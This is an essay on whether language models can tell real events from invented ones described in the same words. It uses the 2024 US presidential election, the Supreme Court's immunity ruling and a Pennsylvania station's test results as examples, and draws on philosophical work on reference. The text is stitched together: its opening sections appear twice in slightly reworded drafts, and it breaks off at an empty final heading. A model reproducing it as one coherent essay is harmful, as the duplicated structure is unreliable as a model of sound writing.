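# Whether language models can tell real events from invented ones described in the same words, with the 2024 US presidential election as the test case

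## What does it mean for a model to tell a real event from an invented one?

A large language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. That text includes news reports, forecasts, novels, satire and mistakes, mostly without labels, and a sentence about a real event can match one about an invented event word for word. It is an open question whether a trained model represents the difference internally. The 2024 US presidential election is a good test case because nobody seriously disputes the result and because, on the morning of the vote, the best-known forecasts gave both candidates about the same chance. No published study appears to have fully compared real and invented accounts of this election, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other events.

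Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, defeated Kamala Harris, the Democrat and sitting vice president, in the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. A candidate wins the presidency by winning a majority of the 538 electors appointed by the states. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* lists 312 electoral votes for Trump and 226 for Harris. The popular vote was closer, with 49.8 percent for Trump and 48.3 percent for Harris, according to *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024) from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

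The sentences "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" and "Kamala Harris won the 2024 US presidential election" differ only in the winner's name. Both are grammatical, and either could have been a newspaper headline. Only the first describes a real event, but a reader who didn't know who won could not tell that from the wording.

### What happens inside a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A large model has billions of them, and they store whatever it has learned about American elections. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), and any documents or search results that come with the question.

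To process a context, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them through a long series of arithmetic steps that combine each token with the ones before it. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and researchers call the activations for a sentence the model's "internal representation" of that sentence. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model computes new activations for each text. Running the same context through the same weights produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences, so any difference inside the model between the Trump sentence and the Harris sentence must come from the weights or the context.

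How much a model's weights can help it recognize a real event depends on its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For a model with a cutoff in September 2024, the election is a post-cutoff event. Its weights may hold information from many polls, campaign speeches and predictions, but not from any report of the result. If such a model names the winner without help from the context, it has guessed correctly.

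Researchers have two main ways to measure how a model treats a sentence. One is surprise, meaning how improbable the model finds a text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so for a text of N tokens one can add up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really came next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all the tokens before it) )

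A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, it was as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The other measure is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to the model's activations on statements already labelled true or false, then use to score new statements. Both measure the model rather than the election, so one can't assume that a low perplexity or a high probe score has much to do with truth.

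### Three things "identical descriptions" can mean

Two descriptions are literally identical if they use the same words in the same order, even if the world has changed between them. The sentence "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" stated a fact by January 2025, but it was not true on 4 November 2024, because nobody had won yet. Someone who wrote it that day was writing a prediction in the past tense, or a story.

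Court rulings are an even sharper example, because a ruling can make a sentence true on a particular day. In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Trump on four counts, alleging that he had conspired to overturn his loss in the 2020 election. Trump argued that a former president is immune from prosecution for his official acts. The trial court rejected the argument on 1 December 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision early in 2024. On 1 July 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his "conclusive and preclusive" constitutional authority (such as pardons), at least presumptive immunity for all his other official acts, and none for unofficial ones. SCOTUSblog's docket page, *Trump v. United States* (2024), records that the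 Court voted six to three, vacated the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back. The sentence "The Supreme Court has held that former presidents have some immunity from prosecution for official acts" was therefore false on 30 June 2024 and true a day later.

The longer sentence is a better example than "Former presidents have some immunity from prosecution for official acts" because it reports an act with a date. The majority presented this immunity as something the Constitution's separation of powers requires. On that view, the shorter sentence had always been true, and the two lower courts were wrong.

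More often, "identical" means that two sentences differ in only one element. Such a matched pair describes a real event and an invented one in sentences of the same length, style and level of detail. The Trump and Harris sentences are one example. For the court case, the real sentence could be "On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity for official acts", and the invented one would replace "at least presumptive immunity" with "no immunity".

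When a true sentence and a false one use different words, the model's activations will differ too, which proves very little about whether the model can tell which is true. The activations for "Harris" and "Trump" also differ in a sentence about breakfast. An experimenter can control for this with many pairs of sentences in which the true one sometimes names Harris and sometimes Trump. For example, "Harris won California" and "Trump won Texas" are both true, and swapping the names makes both false. If some feature of the activations follows the true sentences across such swaps, the name can't explain it.

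Matching the real and invented sentences is also harder when they contain figures. "Kamala Harris won with 312 electoral votes" changes only the winner's name, but it describes a larger win than the one she came close to. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 229,726 more votes for her, split the right way among Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, would have made her president. Those states have 15, 19 and 10 electors, so she would have won by 270 to 268. Keeping 312 makes the invented sentence less plausible, while changing it makes the two sentences differ in both name and number.

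Then there are invented events that borrow only the form of real ones, with no true original behind them. Pennsylvania had one nine days before the election. On the evening of 27 October 2024 the local television station WNEP, during a Formula 1 race, showed a graphic at the bottom of the screen with the state's presidential result. According to The Washington Times (2024), it had 100 percent of the votes counted and Harris ahead by 52 percent to 47, with 3,293,712 votes to Trump's 2,997,793. The station called it a mistake. As O'Rourke (2024), in *An ABC News affiliate in Pennsylvania accidentally aired test election results*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the station explained that the figures were randomly generated, of the sort newsrooms use to test their equipment before an election. The graphic had the layout and the precision of a real count, and no count had taken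 place. (Pennsylvania later went to Trump.)

The equivalent in law would be a complete Supreme Court opinion in a lawsuit that nobody ever filed. Anyone could copy the format of the real decision in *Trump v. United States*, which has a docket number (23–939), an argument date (25 April 2024), a decision date, a paragraph that begins with "Held", and a list of which justices joined which opinion. No real ruling would contradict the invented one, whereas the real ruling in *Trump v. United States* contradicts a version of it that finds no immunity. A lawyer could look up the docket number, but a model working from its weights alone can at most fail to find a match for the case, which is weak evidence because training data also omit many real cases.

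### True, plausible, familiar, presented as true

When people say that a story "looks real", they may mean that it is true, that it is plausible, that they have come across it before, or that someone is presenting it as fact. A famous event usually has all four properties, so it is hard to tell which one a model is responding to. But a story can have some of these properties and not others, and the 2024 election has examples for each property.

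A claim's plausibility is how likely it looks on the evidence someone had beforehand. At six in the morning on election day, the forecasting site 538 (2024) gave Harris a 50-in-100 chance of winning the Electoral College and Trump a 49-in-100 chance. In the forecaster Nate Silver's (2024) final run that night, Harris won 40,012 of 80,000 simulations, Trump won 39,718, and 270 were ties. On these forecasts, "Harris won" was about as plausible as "Trump won", though it turned out to be false. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*, a notice from a social-science data archive at the University of Michigan, describes a model by Enns and colleagues that used data from 100 days before the vote and gave Harris only a 25 percent chance. But events with a 25 percent chance happen often, and no forecast available on 5 November justified treating a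 Harris victory as an obvious invention. True claims can also be very improbable. Trump received 77,284,118 votes on the Council's count, and before the election the odds against that exact figure, as against any other, were enormous. This is one reason to be careful about using surprise to judge whether a claim is true.

A claim's familiarity depends on how often it, or something close to it, appeared in training. "Trump won the 2020 election" is false, but so many people have asserted, reported or rebutted it that any model trained on recent English text will have processed it many times. In 2024, Harris won one of Nebraska's five electoral votes and Trump won one of Maine's four. Both facts are in the National Archives table, but they must appear far less often than the national totals. A model that treated familiar claims as true would tend to be right about "Trump won in 2024" but accept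 the false claim about 2020 and reject the true ones about Nebraska and Maine.

Whether a text presents a claim as true is separate from whether the claim is true. WNEP's graphic presented a false result as a final count, while Enns and colleagues presented a Trump victory, which did happen, only as the more likely outcome. Novelists use the plain past tense of a news report for events that they and their readers know never happened.

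If a model responds differently to a newspaper's report that Trump won and a short story in which Harris did, the difference could come from truth, plausibility, familiarity or presentation. The informative cases are those where these properties conflict, such as a false claim that is plausible, familiar and confidently worded, set beside a true one that is obscure. I think there could still be a difference to find when plausibility, familiarity and presentation are held equal, even though a model receives only text, because a real event leaves many separate traces that fit together. Trump's victory fits with JD Vance being vice president, with the oath of office in January 2025, and with thousands of later reports that take both for granted. "Harris won" conflicts with all of them, and that conflict could show up in a model even if nobody had ever written that she lost.

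## What does it mean for a model to tell a real event from an invented one?

A large language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. This text mixes news reports with forecasts, novels, satire and mistakes, mostly unlabeled, and a sentence about a real event can match a sentence about an invented one word for word. It is an open question whether a trained model internally represents the difference. The 2024 US presidential election is a good test case because the result is officially recorded and, on the morning of the vote, two of the best-known forecasts gave both candidates about the same chance. No published study appears to have run the full test on this election, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other events.

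Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, defeated Kamala Harris, the Democrat and sitting vice president, in the US presidential election of 5 November 2024. A candidate becomes president by winning a majority of the Electoral College's 538 electors, whom the states appoint. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* lists 312 electoral votes for Trump and 226 for Harris. The popular vote was closer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024) puts Trump at 49.8 percent and Harris at 48.3 percent.

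The sentences "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" and "Kamala Harris won the 2024 US presidential election" are both grammatical and equally long, and either could have been a newspaper headline. Only the first describes a real event, but a reader who did not know the result could not tell that from the wording.

### What happens inside a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A large model has billions of them, and they store whatever it has learned about American elections. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), and any documents or search results that come with the question.

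A language model splits its context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them through a long series of arithmetic steps that combine each token with the ones before it. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers call the activations for a sentence the model's "internal representation" of that sentence. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model computes new activations for each text. Apart from rounding, the weights and the context determine the activations, so any difference inside a model between the Trump sentence and the Harris sentence must come from the weights or the context.

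The weights' contribution depends on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The election is a post-cutoff event for a model with a September 2024 cutoff. The weights of such a model may hold a great deal about polls, campaign speeches and predictions, but nothing from reports of the result. If the model names the winner without help from the context, it has made a lucky guess.

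Researchers have two common ways to measure how a model treats a sentence. One is surprise, meaning how improbable the model finds a text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so for a text of N tokens one can add up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really came next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all the tokens before it) )

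A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, it was as unsure as someone picking among 20 equally likely tokens. The other measure is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to the model's activations for statements already labelled true or false, then use to score new statements. Both measures describe the model rather than the election, so experiments have to show whether low perplexity or a high probe score has much to do with truth.

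### Three things "identical descriptions" can mean

Literally identical descriptions use the same words in the same order, and only the world they describe differs. The sentence "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" was not true on 4 November 2024, because nobody had won it yet. Anyone who wrote it that day was writing a prediction in the past tense, or a story. By January 2025, the same sentence was true.

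A court ruling is an even clearer example, because it can make a sentence true on a single day. In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Trump on four counts, alleging that he had conspired to overturn the 2020 election after losing it. Trump argued that a former president is immune from prosecution for his official acts. The trial court rejected the argument on 1 December 2023, and a federal appeals court agreed early in 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. United States* (2024) on 1 July 2024. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his "conclusive and preclusive" constitutional authority (such as pardons), at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for unofficial ones. The vote was six to three, and the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back,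 according to *Trump v. United States* (2024), the docket page on SCOTUSblog, a site that follows the Court. The sentence "The Supreme Court has held that former presidents have some immunity from prosecution for official acts" was therefore false until the day of the ruling.

The longer sentence is a better example than "Former presidents have some immunity from prosecution for official acts" because it reports an act with a date. The majority presented this immunity as something the Constitution's separation of powers requires. On that view, the shorter sentence had been true all along, and the two lower courts had got it wrong.

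More often, "identical" means alike in everything but one element. A matched pair of this kind has one sentence about a real event and one about an invented event, with the same length, style and level of detail. The Trump and Harris sentences are one such pair. For the court case, a pair could be "On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity for official acts" and the same sentence with "no immunity" in place of "at least presumptive immunity".

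Different words produce different activations, so a difference in activations alone proves very little. The activations for "Harris" and "Trump" differ even in a sentence about breakfast. An experimenter can control for this by collecting many pairs in which the true sentence sometimes names Harris and sometimes Trump. "Harris won California" and "Trump won Texas" are both true of 2024, and swapping the names makes both false. If some feature of the activations distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones across these pairs, the name can't explain it.

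Matching is also harder when the sentences contain figures. "Kamala Harris won with 312 electoral votes" changes only the name in the true sentence about Donald Trump, but it describes a much larger win than the one she came close to. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 229,726 more votes for her, in the right mix across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, would have made her president. Those states have 15, 19 and 10 electors, so she would have won by 270 to 268. The experimenter can keep 312 and make the invented sentence somewhat less plausible, or change it to 270 and have the two sentences differ in both the name and the number.

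Then there are invented events that borrow only the form of real ones, with no true original behind them. Pennsylvania had one nine days before the election. On the evening of 27 October 2024 the local television station WNEP, during a Formula 1 race, showed a graphic at the bottom of the screen with the state's presidential result. According to The Washington Times (2024), it had 100 percent of the votes counted and Harris ahead by 52 percent to 47, with 3,293,712 votes to Trump's 2,997,793. The station called it a mistake. As O'Rourke (2024), in *An ABC News affiliate in Pennsylvania accidentally aired test election results*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the station explained that the figures were randomly generated, of the sort that newsrooms use to test their equipment before an election. The graphic had the layout and the precision of a real count, and no count had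 taken place. (Pennsylvania later went to Trump.)

The legal equivalent would be a complete Supreme Court opinion in a lawsuit that nobody ever filed. The real decision in *Trump v. United States* has a docket number (23–939), an argument date (25 April 2024), a decision date, a paragraph that begins with "Held", and a list of which justices joined which opinion. Anyone could invent these details for an imaginary case. The "no immunity" version of *Trump v. United States* contradicts a real ruling, but an opinion in an imaginary lawsuit has no real ruling to contradict. A lawyer can look up the docket number, while a model working from its weights alone can at most fail to find a match for the case. That is weak evidence that the case is invented, since training data leave out plenty of real cases too.

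### True, plausible, familiar, presented as true

When people say that a story "looks real", they may mean that it is true, that it is plausible, that they have come across it before, or that someone is presenting it as fact. A story about a famous event usually has all four properties, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has detected. But a story can have any one of these properties while lacking others, as examples from elections show.

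Plausibility is how likely a claim looks on the evidence someone had beforehand. At six in the morning on election day, the forecasting site 538 (2024) gave Harris a 50-in-100 chance of winning the Electoral College and Trump a 49-in-100 chance. In the forecaster Nate Silver's (2024) final simulation, run at midnight, Harris won 40,012 of 80,000 runs and Trump won 39,718, with 270 ties. On these forecasts, "Harris won" was about as plausible before the vote as "Trump won", though it turned out to be false. *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*, a notice from ICPSR, a social-science data archive at the University of Michigan, describes a model by Enns and colleagues that used data from 100 days before the vote and gave Harris only a 25 percent chance. Even that chance was too high to justify treating her victory as an obvious invention.

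True claims can also be very improbable. Trump received 77,284,118 votes by the Council's count, and before the election that exact figure was extremely unlikely, as was every other exact figure. This is one reason to be careful about using surprise to judge whether a claim is true.

A claim is familiar to a model if it, or something close to it, appeared often in training. Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but so many people have asserted, reported or rebutted the claim that Trump won it that a model trained on recent English text has almost certainly processed that claim many times. In 2024, Harris won one of Nebraska's five electoral votes and Trump won one of Maine's four. Both facts are in the National Archives table, but they presumably appear far less often than the national totals. A model that treated familiar claims as true would do well on "Trump won in 2024", but it could wrongly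 accept that he won in 2020 and reject that Harris won an electoral vote in Nebraska.

Whether a text presents a claim as true is separate from whether the claim is true. WNEP's graphic presented a false result as a finished count, while Enns and colleagues presented a Trump victory, which did happen, only as the more likely outcome. Novelists write in the past tense, as a news report does, about events that they and their readers agree never happened.

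A model might respond differently to a newspaper's report that Trump won and to a short story in which Harris did, and any of the four properties could explain the difference. The informative cases are those where the properties don't coincide, such as a false claim that is plausible, familiar and confidently worded, set beside a true one that is obscure. Even if an experimenter holds plausibility, familiarity and presentation equal, a model that receives only text may still be able to tell real events from invented ones, because a real event leaves many separate traces that are consistent with each other. Trump's victory fits with JD Vance's vice presidency, the oath of office in January 2025, and many later reports that take both for granted. "Harris won" conflicts with all of them, and that conflict could in principle affect a model's activations even if no text in its training data had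 explicitly denied the sentence.

### What a model writes and what its activations contain

The most direct test is to ask a model who won, but a model can write a sentence for many reasons other than its truth. If a user asks for an alternate history in which Harris wins, the model will probably write one, even if it can tell that she lost. Developers may have trained it to refer users elsewhere when they ask about the election, so that it gives no answer. A correct answer can also mislead, because if the context includes a search result that names Trump as the winner, the model may simply copy the name, and might have copied "Harris" just as readily from a doctored page.

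Activations avoid some of these problems, because a model computes them whether it is writing a story, declining to answer or copying. A probe might give "Harris won" a low score even in a story that treats her victory as a fact. But the probe may be detecting something else, such as familiarity, that happened to go along with truth in the statements researchers used to fit it. Even where activations do contain information about truth, the model may not use it in choosing its words, and then that information doesn't help the person reading the answer.

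Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, which the companies behind many of the strongest models keep private, so outside researchers often have only the written answers. Where both kinds of evidence are available, disagreements between them help show what kind of fix a model needs. A model that writes "Harris won" while its activations look like those for other false statements needs a different fix from a model whose activations for that claim look like those for true statements.

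## Can one sentence have two internal representations, one when true and one when false?

A model can't represent the same sentence in the same context one way when it is true and another way when it is false, because its weights and context determine its activations. If it is given "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" the day before the vote and again after the result, with the same surrounding text, the activations will match. Many chat services put the current date in the system prompt, which changes the context but doesn't identify the winner.

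In practice, people often get different answers to the same question, mostly because the software picks each next token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. Answers may still vary even if the software always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the way a server organises its sums can change the last digits. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company attributes the variation mainly to server load, which keeps changing how many requests a server processes together. Load may well rise on an election night, but it would rise whoever was winning, so nobody could work out the winner from the rounding errors.

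Any difference that carries information about the election must therefore come from different weights or different context. For example, one model could have training data to the end of 2023 and another could have data into 2025. Each receives the Trump sentence and the Harris sentence, with no other text. The table lists what the training data could contribute to each of the four sets of activations.

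| Model | "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" | "Kamala Harris won the 2024 US presidential election" |
|---|---|---|
| Data to the end of 2023 | Trump as a former president seeking the Republican nomination; no result | Harris as vice president to Joe Biden, who was running again; no result |
| Data into 2025 | Reports of his win, and many later texts that take it for granted | Reports of her defeat, plus forecasts and fiction in which she wins |

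Within a row the weights are the same, so any difference comes from the sentences. For the 2023 model, it can come from the names and from what text from 2023 implied about each person's chances, but not from the election result. Biden did not withdraw until July 2024, so the 2023 model may well assign the Harris sentence a lower probability. An experimenter who saw that gap might think the model had detected a falsehood, when the false sentence was only less probable to the model.

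Within a column, the sentence is the same and the weights differ, but the raw activations are hard to compare because separately trained models start from random weights and can store similar information in different places. A fairer comparison is the gap between the Trump and Harris sentences in each model, measured by, for example, surprise or the score of a truth probe fitted to that model. If the gap is much wider in the 2025 model, the extra training text is probably responsible. But that text covers Harris's nomination and the whole campaign as well as the result, so it would be better to compare a model whose data stop on 4 November 2024 with one whose data run a few weeks longer.

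Researchers can also change the weights by training a model further on false reports, or change the context by adding a document. Either change can give the same sentence different activations.

### Two worlds with the same text

Two worlds could have identical texts up to the end of 4 November 2024, even though Trump wins the next day in one and Harris wins in the other. In the actual election, Harris needed fewer than 250,000 more votes across three states to win, and that many people could change their minds or stay at home without leaving any trace in print beforehand.

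A developer in each world now trains a model on the text up to that date, using the same software and the same random starting weights. Apart from rounding differences, the two models are identical, and so are their activations when they process the Trump sentence. The sentence is true in one world and false in the other, but nothing in the models corresponds to that difference.

Some notation helps to show exactly what follows. Let D be everything that shaped the weights, C the prompt, A the activations and Y the winner. Training also involves random choices S, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents, and computation adds rounding noise N. So the activations are some function of these:

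A = f(D, S, C, N)

Someone who already has D and C can be unsure about A only because of S and N. Random number generators and rounding have nothing to do with who wins an election, so any given set of activations is as probable in one world as in the other:

P(A | D, C, Y = Trump) = P(A | D, C, Y = Harris)

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

P(Y | A, D, C) = P(Y | D, C)

Given the corpus and the prompt, the activations are independent of the outcome, so they provide no further information about who won.

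A model may still learn something like a forecast from the polls, economic figures and approval ratings in its corpus. With an October 2024 cutoff, it could lean towards Trump, who won. But such a lean can be right no more often than the larger of P(Y = Trump | D, C) and P(Y = Harris | D, C). For this election, that limit was about 50 percent if 538's final forecast was a fair summary of the evidence, and about 75 percent if the model by Enns and colleagues was. We can't tell from a single election which was closer.

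The argument doesn't assume that election results are a matter of chance. If the text written up to 4 November had made Trump's victory certain, there could be no second world with the same text and a different winner, and a good enough model might confidently predict his win. That would still be forecasting, because the model's confidence would come from the causes of the result, not from the result itself.

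D also has to include people's ratings of the model's answers, as well as documents. After the main stage of training, companies usually collect these ratings and train the model further on them. If people rate answers about the election in December 2024, their ratings depend on who won. The result could then enter the model's weights even if all its training documents date from before the vote.

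The formula also covers the 2025 model. In *Understanding AI*, a paper on whether language models grasp meaning, Lyre (2024) imagines a man called Papageno who has grown up in a bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no direct contact with the world. Lyre points out that any information that comes through media could in principle be fake. If forgers had written the same reports of Trump's victory, character for character, a model trained on the forgeries would have the same weights as one trained on the genuine reports. But nobody has reason to believe in forgery on that scale, so P(Y = Trump | D, C) is practically 1 for the 2025 model, whose corpus, unlike the 2023 model's, contains reports that people wrote because he won.

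### Prompts that the event caused

An event after the cutoff can still affect a model's activations through the prompt. A newspaper article from 7 November 2024 would have read differently if Harris had won, so when someone pastes it into the prompt, C depends on Y. P(Y | D, C) may then be far from P(Y | D), and the activations can encode the result. Even a question about what Vice President Vance did in March 2025 reveals the winner without mentioning the election.

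Even the bare sentence is some evidence when people write it freely, since after an election more people write that the real winner won than that the loser did. Suppose a model's prior, the probability it gives a claim from training alone, is even between the two candidates. Suppose also (the number is made up) that nine in ten flat statements about a result name the true winner. Then the right probability that Trump won, given the sentence "Trump won", is

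0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

But the same calculation for "Harris won" gives a 0.9 probability that Harris won. A model trained before the election could reasonably treat either sentence as probably true. This is useful in ordinary conversation but doesn't help the model tell which sentence is true. When an experimenter deliberately presents both sentences, which one the model receives no longer depends on what happened.

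Experimenters can also let that connection back in by accident. Someone who writes matched pairs in 2025 may copy the real sentence from a news report and make up the other one. The copied sentence may then contain an exact vote count or some odd local detail that the made-up one lacks. A model with an early cutoff could pick out the real sentence from such details, though its weights hold nothing about the event. (A forger can add odd details too, so this only works when the inventor has been lazy.)

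### Whether content can differ when activations do not

Long before there were language models, philosophers argued about whether two people who match in every inner respect could be thinking or talking about different things. If they can, the two models of 4 November might differ in what their sentences mean even though all their numbers are the same.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst. He set the example in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar1 is an ordinary English speaker on Earth, and Oscar2 is his counterpart on Twin Earth. They may share every feeling and thought, yet "water" applies to H2O when Oscar1 uses it and to XYZ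 when Oscar2 does. Putnam concluded that a speaker's inner state doesn't determine a word's extension, the set of things the word is true of. He wrote that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Philosophers call such views externalism.

One objection to the story is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar1 could not have an exact duplicate on a planet without water. The objection doesn't apply to language models, because two computers can store exactly the same weights.

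Putnam also distinguished narrow psychological states, which require only that the person who has them exists, from wide ones, which require something else to exist too. His example of a wide state is jealousy in its ordinary sense, since nobody can be jealous of a person who doesn't exist. A model's activations are like narrow states, because one can describe them completely without mentioning anything outside the computer. Whether a model's output is true, or is about a real election, depends on the world as well.

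The election worlds are not quite like Twin Earth, because the name "Trump" has the same history in both up to 4 November and refers to the same man. So "Trump won" makes the same claim in both worlds but is true in only one. The phrase "the winner of the 2024 election" is closer to "water", since it refers to Trump in one world and Harris in the other, while the activations for it stay the same.

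In the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, which Koch (2025) presents in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, a name refers to its bearer because of the name's history. Someone first gives the name to its bearer, either by naming a person who is present or by stipulating that the name belongs to whatever fits a description. Speakers then pass the name along, and people far down the chain can use it for the same bearer without being able to identify him. Kripke's example is a man who has heard that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist but couldn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. Koch adds the example of Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, and the only thing she hears about him is the false claim that he was not born in the United States. If she then asks whether Obama is still alive, her question is about Obama.

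Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They compare Luke, a student who texts "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the same words. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is this false one, which he has just read in a short article. They argue that his word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Language models are trained on text from the same community, so their words might refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that they do, and they leave open whether a model counts as part of the community.

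Luke's message also shows that this would settle little about truth. If a model's words refer, then "Harris won" is as much about Harris as "Harris lost" is, even though it is false. According to externalism, the name refers to her because of how it was used in the past, and a probe fitted to activations can't detect that history.

The history of a name distinguishes some invented events from real ones. The use of "Kamala Harris" traces back to a person, while the use of an imaginary lawsuit's title traces back to whoever made it up. But the model gets only the name and the text around it, so it can't recover the name's origin unless that text reveals it.

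### Doubts about inherited reference

Kripke's account requires anyone who receives a name to intend to use it for the same bearer as before, which seems to be a problem for machines. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new use, so his "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he argues that training can do the same job because it makes a model continue the uses of a name in its training texts. On his view, people need the intention only when they first pick up a name. After that, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently, and a system without intentions can't make that decision.

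Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects to Koch's claim that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts do, since a text may record someone describing a red beach ball in front of him, which a model without eyes can't do. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant only that developers build models to continue human uses of names, by whatever mechanism. He adds that people can refer to things they have never perceived, so a lack of eyes doesn't prevent reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, another reply to Koch, denies that the names a model uses connect to human chains of communication, but allows that its outputs can be true or false.

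Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised an earlier doubt in 2020, with a story that Lyre retells. Two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their messages very accurately. Bender and Koller say that it would not grasp what the messages mean. It might use "coconut" just as the islanders do without being able to connect the word to coconuts. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, so they say the same about models that learn from text alone.

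Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they ask only whether a system's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether the system can learn what its words are about. Both sides could be right, since Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. The octopus is the more relevant example for the 2024 election, because the question is whether a model has learned something that separates the real event from the invented one, which inheriting a name doesn't guarantee.

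Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make a similar distinction between inferential competence, the ability to relate words to one another, such as by deducing one statement from others, and referential competence, the ability to connect words with things, such as by recognising a chair. They find good evidence that models have inferential competence and regard referential competence as more controversial. A model that rejects "Harris won" because it conflicts with "Vance is vice president" needs only inferential competence, provided its training text is accurate.

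They also doubt that an inherited causal link is enough for grounding, the connection between what a model says and the event it is about. On some theories, grounding also requires a standard of correctness that depends on how the world is. They report an argument by Mollo and Millière that human feedback during training can provide this standard. In the election case, a rater who knows the result would provide it by marking "Harris won" as wrong, but a rater who worked before the vote had no result to check against.

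Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference, but objects that a historical chain doesn't explain how a model uses its numbers to select and combine what goes with a name. The chain may explain why "Harris" is about Harris, but finding out what the activations for "Harris won" contain takes experiments. Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist side, which holds that meaning depends on what is inside the speaker. On that view, the two models of 4 November would mean exactly the same by every sentence.

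### An event that no training text reports

Words can have inherited reference only if someone earlier in the chain used them for the same thing. This seems to exclude most events after a model's training cutoff, but not the 2024 election, which people were writing about years in advance. The phrase "the 2024 US presidential election" works like a name whose reference is fixed by description, which Kripke's account allows. On that account, a model with data to the end of 2023 inherits the phrase and its reference. If it outputs "Trump won the 2024 US presidential election", the sentence is true and about the real Trump and the real election, even though the model has no information from the vote. "Harris won" would be about the same election.

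The Supreme Court's immunity ruling is a harder case. By the end of 2023, Trump's immunity claim was already in the courts, and writers could speculate about what the Supreme Court might do. A model trained on that text could output "The Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have some immunity". Its words for the Court and for former presidents would refer, and the later ruling would make the sentence true. But nobody had used a phrase to refer to the ruling itself, because it hadn't happened yet, so the model has no earlier use from which to inherit that reference.

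Nobody in 2023 was speculating about WNEP's mistaken election graphic. A model at that time might by chance produce a story in which a Pennsylvania television station shows a made-up result during a motor race. The word "Pennsylvania" would refer to the state, and the story would match a later event. On a causal theory, the story would still not be about WNEP's graphic, because the graphic played no part in producing it.

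Koch notes a proposal by Michaelson that what a name refers to at one time may depend partly on what happens afterwards, and he cites Ball and Jackman for similar views. If they are right, a phrase from 2023 such as "the immunity ruling" might refer to the decision of July 2024 because of how people later used it. The phrase could then refer to different rulings in two models with the same weights, in worlds where the Court ruled differently. The models' activations would still be identical, so the difference in reference would not help anyone read the Court's decision from the model.

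Koch suggests that when someone familiar with a name uses it in a chat, the model can then use the name to refer to the same thing. The model would keep this ability only within that chat, since most current models don't learn from their users' messages. So a lawyer who mentions *Trump v. United States* to a model with a 2023 cutoff could give it a way to refer to the 2024 decision. If she mentioned a case that no court ever heard, the model could use that name just as fluently.

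## What separates real from invented events that a model has read about?

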